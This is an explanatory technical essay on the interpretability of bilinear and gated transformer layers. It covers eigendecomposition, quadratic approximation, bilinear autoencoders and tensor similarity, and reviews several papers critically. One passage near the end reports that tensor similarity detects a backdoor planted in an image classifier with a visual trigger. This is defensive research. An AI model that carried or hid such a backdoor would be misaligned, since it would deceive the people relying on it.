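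The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary in a bilinear layer, but it matters in a gated one. If the two rows of a SwiGLU neuron are equal, then $r = g$ and its interaction matrix has a single eigenvector, along that row. The output is 15.71 when $g$ is 4 and 0.29 when $g$ is −4, but the quadratic part is 8 in both cases. In a picture of this eigenvector, only one of the blue and red patterns would strongly activate the neuron, and we couldn't tell which one from the interaction matrix.

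The size of the remainder depends on the gate inputs. If $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, the mean squared output is the sum of the mean squares of the quadratic part and the remainder. For a single neuron, the remainder is never larger in magnitude than the quadratic part, because tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the quadratic part provides at least half of the mean squared output. It provides nearly all of it when the gate inputs are very small. If $g$ and $r$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero, the quadratic part provides about 70% when $g$ has a standard deviation of 1, and about 51% when the standard deviation is 4. In a whole layer, the share can be higher or lower, because contributions from different neurons may cancel in one part and not in the other.

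A real model may never receive anything like $-x$, which is a further reason for caution. Suppose one neuron's gate is open on nearly all text and another's is closed on nearly all text. The identity gives both a weight of one half, even though on real inputs the first behaves almost like a full bilinear neuron and the second contributes almost nothing.

One could instead build the interaction matrix from only the neurons whose gates are open. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) describes gated layers as piecewise quadratic functions. With a ReLU gate this description is exact, and all inputs that open the same set of gates share one matrix. (The gates that are open at $x$ are closed at $-x$, so the matrices for $x$ and $-x$ average to half of the full one.) But with thousands of neurons there are so many possible sets that the matrix for one set may apply to hardly any other text.

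*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes each gate at its value on one input, which leaves a linear map that reproduces the layer's output on that input exactly. The method works on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, but every new input needs a new map, because the map for one input may not apply to the next. A single matrix for all inputs is only partly accurate.

### Fitting a quadratic function

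The identity treats every gate the same, whatever its usual input. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) instead fits a polynomial to a given layer by minimising the mean squared error over Gaussian inputs with a given mean and covariance. Using a Gaussian adds as few assumptions as possible about the data beyond these two quantities, which should keep the polynomial from fitting quirks of a particular dataset.

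Finding such a polynomial normally requires running the layer on many samples. Belrose and Rigg calculate it from the weights. For a linear approximation, they need the covariance between each input $x_j$ and each neuron's output $\varphi(y)$, where $\varphi$ is the activation function and $y$ is the weighted sum that enters it. If the inputs are Gaussian, a result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\text{Cov}(\varphi(y), x_j) = \text{Cov}(y, x_j)\;\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(y)],$$

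where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. The last factor depends on only one variable, so an integral over hundreds of dimensions becomes an integral over one.

A quadratic approximation treats every product $x_ix_j$ as an additional input, so it also requires the averages of $\varphi(y)\,x_ix_j$. Each $x_i$ is the sum of a part linear in $y$ and a remainder independent of $y$. After multiplying out, only the averages of $\varphi(y)$, $\varphi(y)\,y$ and $\varphi(y)\,y^2$ are left, and these are again one-dimensional. A gated neuron has an additional factor $r$, which can be split in the same way because it is also Gaussian.

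For a ReLU neuron whose input $z$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the result is

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z^2.$$

This gives 2.00 at $z = 2$ and 0.00 at $z = -2$, both correct to two decimal places. At $z = 4$ it gives 5.39 instead of 4, because inputs that large are too rare in the assumed distribution to affect the coefficients much.

For a gated layer, we can check whether the fitted quadratic term agrees with the half-bilinear identity. Under Gaussian inputs, the second derivatives of the best quadratic function equal the average second derivatives of the original function. For a neuron with the output $r\,\sigma(g)$, the fitted interaction matrix is therefore

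$$Q_{\text{fit}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(g)]\,(wv^T + vw^T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[r\,\sigma''(g)]\,vv^T.$$

If the inputs average zero, the gate inputs $g$ and $-g$ are equally likely. The slopes of SiLU at these two points add to 1, so the average slope is one half. The second term averages to zero because $r$ changes sign between $x$ and $-x$ while $\sigma''(g)$ doesn't. This leaves half of the bilinear neuron's symmetrised matrix, so the two approaches agree.

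The fitted matrix differs from the weights-only matrix when the average gate input isn't zero. If a gate's input has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the activation function's average slope is about 1.01. With a mean of −2, it is about −0.01. The fitted matrix therefore gives nearly full weight to a neuron whose gate is usually open and almost none to one whose gate is usually closed. This makes it the better choice for a real layer, but it requires the mean and covariance of the activations as well as the weights. The fit also includes a linear term, which recovers some of what the quadratic part misses.

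Belrose and Rigg provide a software library that covers gated layers, but they tested the method only on a standard ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. They saved the network at many points during training and fitted a linear and a quadratic function to each version, using artificial inputs from a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit.

The share of output variance that the linear function failed to explain began to rise sharply between training steps 500 and 1,000, and kept rising until about step 4,000. The share that the quadratic function failed to explain stayed nearly constant over the same period. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network moves from linear features to mostly quadratic ones. At the end of training, the quadratic function still explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs.

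They also plotted the leading eigenvector for the digit 3 during an especially long training run. It was easiest to recognise between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps. It later developed visual artefacts, which they attribute to overfitting. The eigenvectors of a fitted quadratic can therefore look like digits even when the network has no bilinear layer.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The table gives the share of variance in single neurons' outputs that the best linear and quadratic functions explain, for independent inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

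| Neuron | Best linear function | Best quadratic function |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73% | 97% |
| SwiGLU, with perpendicular rows of length 1 | 12% | 82% |

A single ReLU neuron reaches 97% without training, so a high figure on MNIST may reflect the shape of ReLU more than anything the network learned. Most of that figure comes from the linear term, which has no eigenvectors. For the SwiGLU neuron, the quadratic term contributes much more, but the total is lower. We therefore shouldn't expect the 95% to carry over to SwiGLU layers, for which Belrose and Rigg report no measurements.

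Their causal test also concerns the linear term. They removed the linear function's ten most important input directions from the test images. Removing four lowered the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to about chance, although a person could still read the digits. This confirms that the linear function captures what the network relies on, but it doesn't test the eigenvectors.

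The quadratic fit and Berkes and Wiskott's significance test are both computationally demanding because they need the covariance matrix of all products of two inputs. For MNIST this matrix has about 95 billion entries, too many to fit in a graphics card's memory. The matrix is easy to handle only when the inputs are independent and standardised. Belrose and Rigg calculated the coefficients for that case and then adjusted them by training on samples from the mixture, so the quadratic functions they tested weren't purely closed-form. They regard quadratic functions as the practical limit for exact calculation. If even the best quadratic function approximates a layer poorly, they think their method can do little by itself.

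### Removing the gate by fine-tuning

A more drastic option is to change the model until its layers are bilinear. Pearce and colleagues do this with a more general form of SiLU,

$$\text{Swish}_\beta(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta z).$$

The activation $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$ is SiLU when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0$ it is $z/2$, so the gated layer is exactly half of a bilinear layer. For every other value of $\beta$, the layer is the sum of that same quadratic part and a remainder. If the weights stay fixed, lowering $\beta$ to zero leaves the quadratic part unchanged and shrinks the remainder to zero. Fine-tuning gives the model a chance to adapt to losing the remainder.

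They tried it on TinyLlama-1.1B, a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered $\beta$ steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million tokens. As a control, they gave the original model the same additional training with its gate intact, because the change of training text could have caused part of any difference.

The model without gates ended with a loss about 0.05 higher than the control's, which makes its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 5% higher. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped. The procedure used about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training and ran on a single graphics card. Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule for lowering $\beta$ and expect that a better schedule or a longer run would reduce the gap.

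This is the most encouraging result for existing models, but it leaves open whether the converted model works the same way as the original. The eigenvectors of the new layers are exact for the converted model, but they could be misleading about the original if fine-tuning moved some computation to other layers or replaced it. Pearce and colleagues report only the loss. One could compare the eigenvectors before and after conversion, or test whether a circuit found in the converted model also predicts the original's behaviour.

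### A gate that keeps the eigenvectors readable

Jason Abohwo and Thomas Mosen, in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, propose training new models with a different gate. Their function, Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS), is in the version they used

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{z - 0.01\,\text{sgn}(z)}{1 + 0.5\,|z|},$$

where $\text{sgn}(z)$ is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of $z$. For $z = 4$ it gives 1.33 and for $z = -4$ it gives −1.33, so the gate never closes for negative inputs as SiLU does. The layer's output is the same for $x$ and $-x$, as in a bilinear layer, and the sign of an eigenvector is again arbitrary.

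The layer still isn't quadratic, because the activation function flattens out towards 2 and −2. With a gate input of 4 and another input of 1, a bilinear neuron gives 4 and an SQS neuron gives 1.33. Doubling both inputs multiplies the bilinear output by 4 but the SQS output by only 2.4. Abohwo and Mosen calculate the interaction matrices from the weights as they would for a bilinear layer, so the matrices' eigencomponents don't add up to the layer's output.

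Abohwo and Mosen's evidence is that SQS eigenvectors closely match the leading eigenvectors of bilinear digit classifiers. The match is weaker for the less important eigenvectors, but the cosine similarity never fell below 0.5. This supports using SQS eigenvectors as pictures of what a digit classifier has learned. The comparison doesn't measure how well a few of them predict the classifier's output. They also trained small language models, but show eigenvectors only for images.

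The final losses were as follows.

| Gate | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 0.1431 | 0.5672 | 1.9065 |
| GELU | 0.0680 | 0.3599 | 1.9061 |
| SwiGLU | 0.0728 | 0.3605 | 1.9042 |
| SQS | 0.0834 | 0.3890 | 1.9020 |

On images, SQS comes much closer to SwiGLU than the bilinear layer does. Abohwo and Mosen claim in one passage that SQS ended with the lowest loss on MNIST, but their table shows that GELU and SwiGLU both did better. On TinyStories, SQS has the lowest loss, but the four losses are within 0.005 of each other. The image results are averages of five runs, but Abohwo and Mosen mention no repeated runs for the language models, so the order could easily be due to chance. The language models also had only four layers with a width of 128 and wrote barely coherent stories.

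### What does a bilinear layer cost?

If bilinear layers performed as well as gated ones, developers could use them from the start and wouldn't need these approximations. Shazeer made the first comparison in transformers in 2020, using models trained to fill in missing text. Gated and bilinear layers have three weight matrices, while standard layers have two, so he gave the gated and bilinear layers 2,048 neurons instead of 3,072 to keep the parameter counts equal.

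| Layer | Loss after full training | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 72.76 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 73.81 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 74.56 |
| GeGLU | 1.633 | 73.96 |

The bilinear layer achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement in loss over ReLU. Differences on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, are less certain because scores typically varied by about 0.4 between runs of an earlier model. On a separate question-answering test, the bilinear layer scored slightly higher than SwiGLU.

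In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) retested many proposed changes to the transformer, including the bilinear layer (which they call LiGLU), in models of about 223 million parameters. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement, but SwiGLU and GeGLU did better than ReLU in pre-training, fine-tuning and translation.

Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear and gated layers in models with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. With equal amounts of data, the final loss was 1.337 for the bilinear layer, 1.332 for a gated layer with ReLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training. With equal training time, the bilinear and SwiGLU losses were nearly equal, at 1.337 and 1.336, because the bilinear model ran faster.

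Bilinear layers' speed advantage may not last in larger models. When Abohwo and Mosen timed single layers with 256 inputs and outputs, SwiGLU took about 14% longer than a bilinear layer. With 2,048 inputs and outputs and the largest batch, it took only about 2% longer. Matrix multiplications take up most of the time in a large layer, and they are the same for both types. Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient code could change their result. For large models, the comparison with equal data is probably the better guide.

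The largest comparison is Logan Riggs's *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. He trained four models of about 500 million parameters each on FineWeb, one for each combination of MLP layer (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (standard or bilinear). Bilinear attention replaces the softmax with a product of two attention patterns. He compared how much data each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

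Bilinear and SwiGLU layers needed basically the same amount of data. The roughly 4% more data in the headline result is due to bilinear attention, even though the models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters. Riggs's wider personal estimate, from 15% worse to 10% better, also concerns the attention variant. In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse. He suspects this was because the developers of the training code had tuned it for standard attention at that size.

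These experiments suggest that replacing SwiGLU with bilinear MLP layers hurts performance little in models of up to 500 million parameters. This might not hold for larger models, because a single bilinear layer always computes a quadratic function, however many neurons it has, whereas a wider gated layer can divide its inputs into more pieces and fit a different quadratic function to each. In *Training nGPT*, which tested models of up to 30 billion parameters, the difference in training loss between SwiGLU and squared ReLU layers grew with model size, reaching 1%. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for bilinear layers at that scale.

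## What can be done about overlapping features and many layers?

An eigendecomposition covers one layer and produces perpendicular directions, but a model's features usually overlap. To allow overlap, researchers have mostly learned components from activations instead of weights. For deeper networks, they have found ways to go from one layer to the next without writing out the polynomial the whole network computes. Nearly all of this work uses small models.

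### Several outputs can separate overlapping features

Many different sets of directions give the same interaction matrix, so one matrix can't reveal overlapping features. Two matrices built from the same features sometimes can. Take the features $f$ and $g$ with a cosine similarity of 0.6 again, and suppose the layer has two outputs with the matrices

$$Q_1 = ff^T + gg^T, \qquad Q_2 = ff^T + 2gg^T.$$

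Neither matrix has $f$ or $g$ as an eigenvector. But if we subtract $t$ times $Q_1$ from $Q_2$, we get

$$Q_2 - tQ_1 = (1 - t)ff^T + (2 - t)gg^T.$$

Only $g$ is left at $t = 1$, and only $f$ is left at $t = 2$. The matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues for every other $t$, so we can find both features exactly by looking for the values of $t$ at which an eigenvalue is zero.

This is a small case of the canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, which writes a three-way array as a sum of outer products of vectors that needn't be perpendicular. It only works if the outputs weight the features differently. If $Q_2 = 2Q_1$, for example, the second output adds no information. It can also fail when features are in superposition. If three features lie in a plane, the outputs can't determine which directions they are, because the squares of any three directions in the plane, no two of them parallel, can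 be combined into any quadratic function of two inputs.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that the neurons of a bilinear layer already form a CP decomposition of its weights. Each neuron contributes the outer product of its two input rows and its output column. It is difficult to replace the neurons with products that are interpretable.

### What a bilinear autoencoder learns

In October 2025, Dooms and Gauderis trained a dictionary of overlapping quadratic functions on a language model's activations. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of directions. Their bilinear autoencoder instead rewrites the matrix $xx^T$, which contains every product $x_ix_j$, as a sum of matrices:

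$$xx^T \approx \sum_i z_i W_i, \qquad z_i = x^T W_i x.$$

Each $W_i$ is a quadratic latent, and $z_i$ is its activation. A quadratic latent has the same form as an interaction matrix, so we can find its eigenvectors in the same way.

Because $x$ and $-x$ have the same $xx^T$, the autoencoder can't distinguish them. One latent can therefore represent a concept that a model stores at both ends of an axis, whereas an SAE has to split it into two features. But in the negation circuit, a latent of the form $(w \cdot x)^2$ could cover the axis shared by the not-good and not-bad features without showing which of them was active.

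Activations of the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model have 1,024 entries, so $xx^T$ has about a million. Dooms and Gauderis avoid writing it out by expanding the squared error:

$$\Big\|\sum_i z_iW_i - xx^T\Big\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} z_iz_j\langle W_i, W_j\rangle - 2\sum_i z_i^2 + |x|^4.$$

Here $\langle W_i, W_j\rangle$ is the sum of the products of the matching entries of two latents. We can calculate it from the vectors that make up the latents. Training takes about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

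An ordinary autoencoder with more features than dimensions can copy its input unless it is limited to a few features at a time. The bilinear version can't do this, because its 8,192 latents are far fewer than the 524,800 distinct products in $xx^T$. Training also penalises latents that are active on many inputs. The penalty depends on the sum of a latent's absolute activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For $n$ inputs, this ratio is 1 if the latent is active on only one of them and $\sqrt{n}$ if it is equally active on all. Halving every activation doesn't change the ratio, so the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by shrinking them all equally.

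The May 2026 paper *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares three versions:

| Version | Activation of a latent | Condition for a high activation |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | $(w \cdot x)^2$ | $x$ is far from a plane, on either side |
| Composite | Weighted sum of a few squares | $x$ is outside an ellipsoid or in part of a hyperboloid, in a few dimensions |
| Quadratic | Any weighted sum | As for composite, in any number of dimensions |

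In the composite version, all latents draw on a shared pool of 16,384 basic terms, but only 0.1% of the mixing weights can be nonzero, which is an average of about 16 terms per latent. The published pseudocode for the atomic version is slightly more flexible than the form in the table, because it multiplies two separately learned linear functions of $x$. Such a product can have one positive and one negative eigenvalue, as a bilinear neuron can.

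Composite latents are meant for concepts that occupy more than one dimension. Suppose a model arranged the months in a circle. The function $(v_1 \cdot x)^2 + (v_2 \cdot x)^2$ has the same value everywhere on a circle centred on zero in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$, so one composite latent could cover all twelve months. An SAE would need several features, each covering part of the circle.

In every layer tested, the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic version the highest. The paper treats this as evidence that concepts occupy several dimensions. I wouldn't put much weight on the ordering, since each version is more flexible than the one before. There is also another reason for composites to do well. If $x = f + 2g$, with two ordinary features, then

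$$xx^T = ff^T + 4gg^T + 2(fg^T + gf^T).$$

Squares of $f$ and $g$ alone can't produce the last term. An autoencoder that has to rebuild $xx^T$ therefore needs latents for pairs of features, even if every feature is a single direction.

The paper also proves that squared latents are far more selective than linear ones, but this result depends on using the same threshold of 0.5 for both. On random inputs of length 1 with 1,024 dimensions, it calculates that $(w \cdot x)^2$ exceeds 0.5 about $10^{56}$ times less often than $w \cdot x$ does. For the square to exceed 0.5, $w \cdot x$ must be above 0.71 or below −0.71. If the linear threshold is raised to 0.71 to match, the squared latent is active twice as often, because it is active for both signs of $w \cdot x$.

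### Shapes in language-model activations

To see what a latent responds to, the researchers plot many tokens' activations in the space spanned by the three leading eigenvectors of the latent's matrix. In layer 18 of the Qwen 3.5 model, five dimensions are enough to describe most composite latents well. Latents of the unrestricted quadratic version spread over many more dimensions, so the simple structure appears only when the autoencoder is constrained to find it.

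*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* describes four common patterns:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Cone: activations spread along one direction | Specific years |
| Cluster: separate groups without a linear order | The tokens of "U.S." within references to the country |
| Interpolation: one concept lies between others | "Drug" lies between coffee, smoking and alcohol |
| Subset: related uses give opposite signs | "In" before a time and "in" before a place |

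The last example must reflect the model's prediction, since the model hasn't yet read the next word when it processes "in".

In their 2025 paper, Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B and presented the most interesting ones. Most concepts were represented linearly, but roughly half the candidates also showed some nonlinear structure. For example, the first digits of years formed a circle whose centre wasn't at zero.

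The plots need some caution because they show only the most active quarter of the tokens. Removing the points near the centre of a structureless round cloud leaves a ring, so an empty centre is weak evidence that the model stores a concept as a circle. The evidence is better if similar tokens are also close to each other along the ring, because the selection doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

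Individual latents aren't very stable. Between autoencoders that differ only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, they agree by 15 to 50%. The spaces that all the latents span together agree by more than 90% when the penalties are similar. A small example shows how both can be true. Let one dictionary contain the latents $a^2$ and $b^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two perpendicular features, and let another contain

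$$\frac{a^2 + b^2}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a^2 - b^2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both dictionaries give exactly the same reconstruction of every input, but matching latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. With mixtures of more than two latents, the similarity can be much lower.

The 2026 paper's formula for the 90% figure is probably misprinted. As printed, it compares the matrices $WW^T$, where $W$ has one row per latent. These matrices contain only the inner products within each dictionary, so any two dictionaries of perpendicular unit-length latents would agree perfectly, even if they had nothing in common. The 2025 paper compares $W^TW$, which avoids this problem, and reports more than 99% agreement between autoencoders trained from different random starting weights. This supports the claim that the overall space is stable, but it also means a single latent is a poor candidate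 for a "true" feature of the model.

Bilinear autoencoders decompose activations rather than a layer's own weights, so they work on Qwen models, whose layers are gated. Both papers describe their analysis as based on weights, but these are the autoencoder's weights, which are learned from text. The method doesn't explain how a layer produced the activations or whether later layers use the shapes in the plots, and the 2026 paper leaves causal tests to future work.

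For a model with bilinear layers, the two approaches would fit together well. Substituting the autoencoder's reconstruction into the layer's output along $u$ gives

$$x^TQx \approx \sum_i z_i \langle Q, W_i\rangle.$$

Each latent would then raise or lower the output by its activation times a fixed number, which we could calculate from the weights. The latents could overlap freely, although the reconstruction error would carry over to the output.

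### Following eigenvectors through the layers

In a simple stack of bilinear layers, each layer's input is the output of the layer below. An eigencomponent $\lambda(v \cdot x)^2$ therefore depends on the lower layer's output along $v$, which is itself a quadratic function. Pearce and colleagues use this in their 2024 workshop paper. They start with the eigenvectors of the last layer and use each one as an output direction for the layer below, until they reach the first layer. For two layers, the logit becomes

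$$\sum_i \lambda_i \Big(\sum_j \mu_{ij}(v_{ij} \cdot x)^2\Big)^2,$$

where $v_{ij}$ and $\mu_{ij}$ are the first layer's eigenvectors and eigenvalues for the output direction $v_i$. Multiplying out the outer square shows which input patterns interact. Two patterns that belong to the same $v_i$ produce a joint term, while the contributions of different $v_i$ simply add up.

The formula is exact, but its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with 300 dimensions, each digit has 300 eigenvectors in the second layer, and each of these has 300 in the first, for 90,000 patterns per digit. A third layer would raise this to 27 million. Six layers with 512 dimensions would give about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$, without counting attention. Pearce and colleagues think the method may help explain toy models but don't expect it to scale to large ones in this form.

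Their two-layer MNIST model was readable because nearly all of this tree could be ignored. With eigenvalues of 1 and −1, the two large second-layer components for 6 described earlier add up to

$$(\text{sharp 6} - \text{vague other})^2 - (\text{sharp other} - \text{vague 6})^2.$$

Some made-up responses show how this separates a real 6 from a similar digit.

| Image | Sharp 6 | Vague other | Sharp other | Vague 6 | Logit |
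|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | $2.5^2 - (-2)^2 = 2.25$ |
| 5 that resembles a 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | $0.5^2 - (-1.5)^2 = -2$ |

Both images have the general shape of a 6, but only the first has enough of its sharp lines to outweigh the penalty for that shape. Pearce and colleagues report the same pattern for the other digits.

### One set of directions per layer

The tree is wasteful because it describes the same first layer 300 times, each time in different coordinates. Dooms and colleagues look for one set of directions per layer that suits the whole network. They call their stacked bilinear networks χ-nets and append a constant 1 to the input so that the network can also compute linear terms. The three-layer network they trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, computes a polynomial of degree 8. Its hidden vectors have 256 entries, or 257 with the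 constant, so the full tensor for one class would have $257^8$, or about $1.9 \times 10^{19}$, entries.

The algorithm works layer by layer, without building this tensor. It first goes up from the embedding, changing the coordinates of each layer so that the weights for different outputs are perpendicular and have length 1. It moves the correction into the next layer, so the network still computes the same function. It then goes back down from the output and calculates how much each direction in a layer contributes to the squared size of the whole tensor. Because of the first pass, the weights of the layers below cancel out of this calculation. The result is one symmetric matrix per layer, whose eigenvectors are the new directions and whose eigenvalues rank them. Directions with small eigenvalues can be deleted. The computing time grows with the fourth power of the width but only linearly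 with depth.

The table compares the effective number of directions with what singular value decomposition finds when it treats each layer separately.

| Position in the network | Layer by itself | Layer as part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Each layer looks complicated when viewed on its own because it contains many directions that the rest of the network hardly uses. This is why Dooms and colleagues could delete about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with only a small loss.

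Products with the constant 1 make up about 90% of the size of the weights in the first two layers. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, so these layers are mostly linear. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors almost directly back to the pixels. But the network is also an easy test of depth, because it behaves much like a linear map followed by a single bilinear layer. Using three layers instead of one raised accuracy only from 83.8% to 85.4%. The researchers expect complex interactions across several layers to be harder to interpret.

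Even in this network, the leading components don't explain every image. In one example, a 3 looked much like a 9, and the component with the strongest positive effect supported 9. The model still classified the image as a 3 by a small margin, because many weaker negative components lowered the logit for 9.

### Comparing whole networks

Tensor similarity, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in May 2026, measures how similar the functions computed by two networks are. Reordering the neurons or swapping $W$ and $V$ changes the weight matrices but not the function, so comparing the matrices directly doesn't work. For a bilinear layer, symmetrising the interaction tensor removes these differences, and two layers with the same symmetrised tensor compute the same function.

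The score is the cosine similarity of the two networks' outputs over all Gaussian inputs, and it can be calculated without any inputs. For one output direction of a bilinear layer without biases, the average product of the outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^TQ_1x)(x^TQ_2x)\big] = 2\,\text{tr}(Q_1Q_2) + \text{tr}(Q_1)\,\text{tr}(Q_2),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. We can use this to check a low-rank approximation. The two-neuron example has the eigenvalues 3 and −1. If $Q_2$ keeps only the 3, the formula gives 24 for the two matrices together, 24 for $Q_1$ with itself and 27 for $Q_2$ with itself. The similarity is $24/\sqrt{24 \times 27} \approx 0.94$.

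Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues ran four tests, three of them on one-layer models. To study forgetting, they trained an SVHN classifier on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9s from the training data and later put them back. The score for the part of the tensor that computes the logit for 9 separated the versions trained with 9s from those trained without them, with almost no similarity between the two groups. The researchers also trained another model from different random starting weights and took the difference between its weights before and after it learned 9. The first model's similarity to this difference fell when it forgot 9 and recovered when it relearned the digit.

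Another model learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It soon fitted the training examples perfectly but solved new ones only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. The similarity scores divided training into three phases: the random start, memorisation and the final solution. They also showed that the weights kept reorganising after accuracy on new examples reached 100%.

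The backdoor test used the black diamond described earlier as the trigger. Directly comparing the weight matrices gave a gap of 0.15 between versions from before and after the change, while tensor similarity gave 0.24. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave the largest gap, 0.62, but requires knowing the trigger in advance.

The fourth test used a two-layer language model with bilinear attention and about 2.9 million parameters. Over 101 saved versions, tensor similarity showed sharp transitions between phases of training, while most other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. This test had no known change to detect, so its transitions are harder to check than those in the other tests. The model also had no MLP layers, so the test provides little evidence about bilinear MLPs in language models.

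A low similarity score between two deep networks may only mean that they compute the same function in different ways. Symmetrising the tensor of a whole network would require building that tensor, so the practical algorithm symmetrises each layer separately. Suppose one network computes $a^2$ and $b^2$ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes $ab$ and then squares it. Both produce $a^2b^2$, but the layer-by-layer algorithm gives them a similarity of 0. A score of 1 still shows that two deep networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor.

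### Is a language model of useful size readable yet?

Tensor transformers have bilinear attention and bilinear MLP layers. Logan Riggs, a senior author on the tensor similarity paper, wrote in 2026 that he can't yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 small, even though he favours the approach and has trained models about four times that size.

This is partly because deep networks compute polynomials of very high degree. One bilinear attention layer computes a polynomial of degree 5, and a bilinear MLP layer doubles the degree, so each block multiplies it by 10. Twelve blocks, the number in GPT-2 small, would reach a degree of $10^{12}$ if we ignore normalisation. We can store this polynomial compactly as a list of layers and calculate some of its properties exactly, but a person still has to find the few parts that explain a given behaviour. This was easy in the SVHN network because the early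 layers were almost linear. Nobody has shown that a language model simplifies in the same way.

The case for continuing is that these models allow exact calculations that ordinary transformers don't, and they perform only slightly worse at the sizes tested so far. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that they would be useful test beds even if developers never adopted them widely. The tools are also new, so Riggs's statement is better evidence about the current state of the field than about what is possible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose comparing individual paths through a small transformer with bilinear MLP layers, which is a sensible next step. If researchers could use such paths to predict how the model behaves on unfamiliar text, that would be much stronger evidence than results from another digit classifier.
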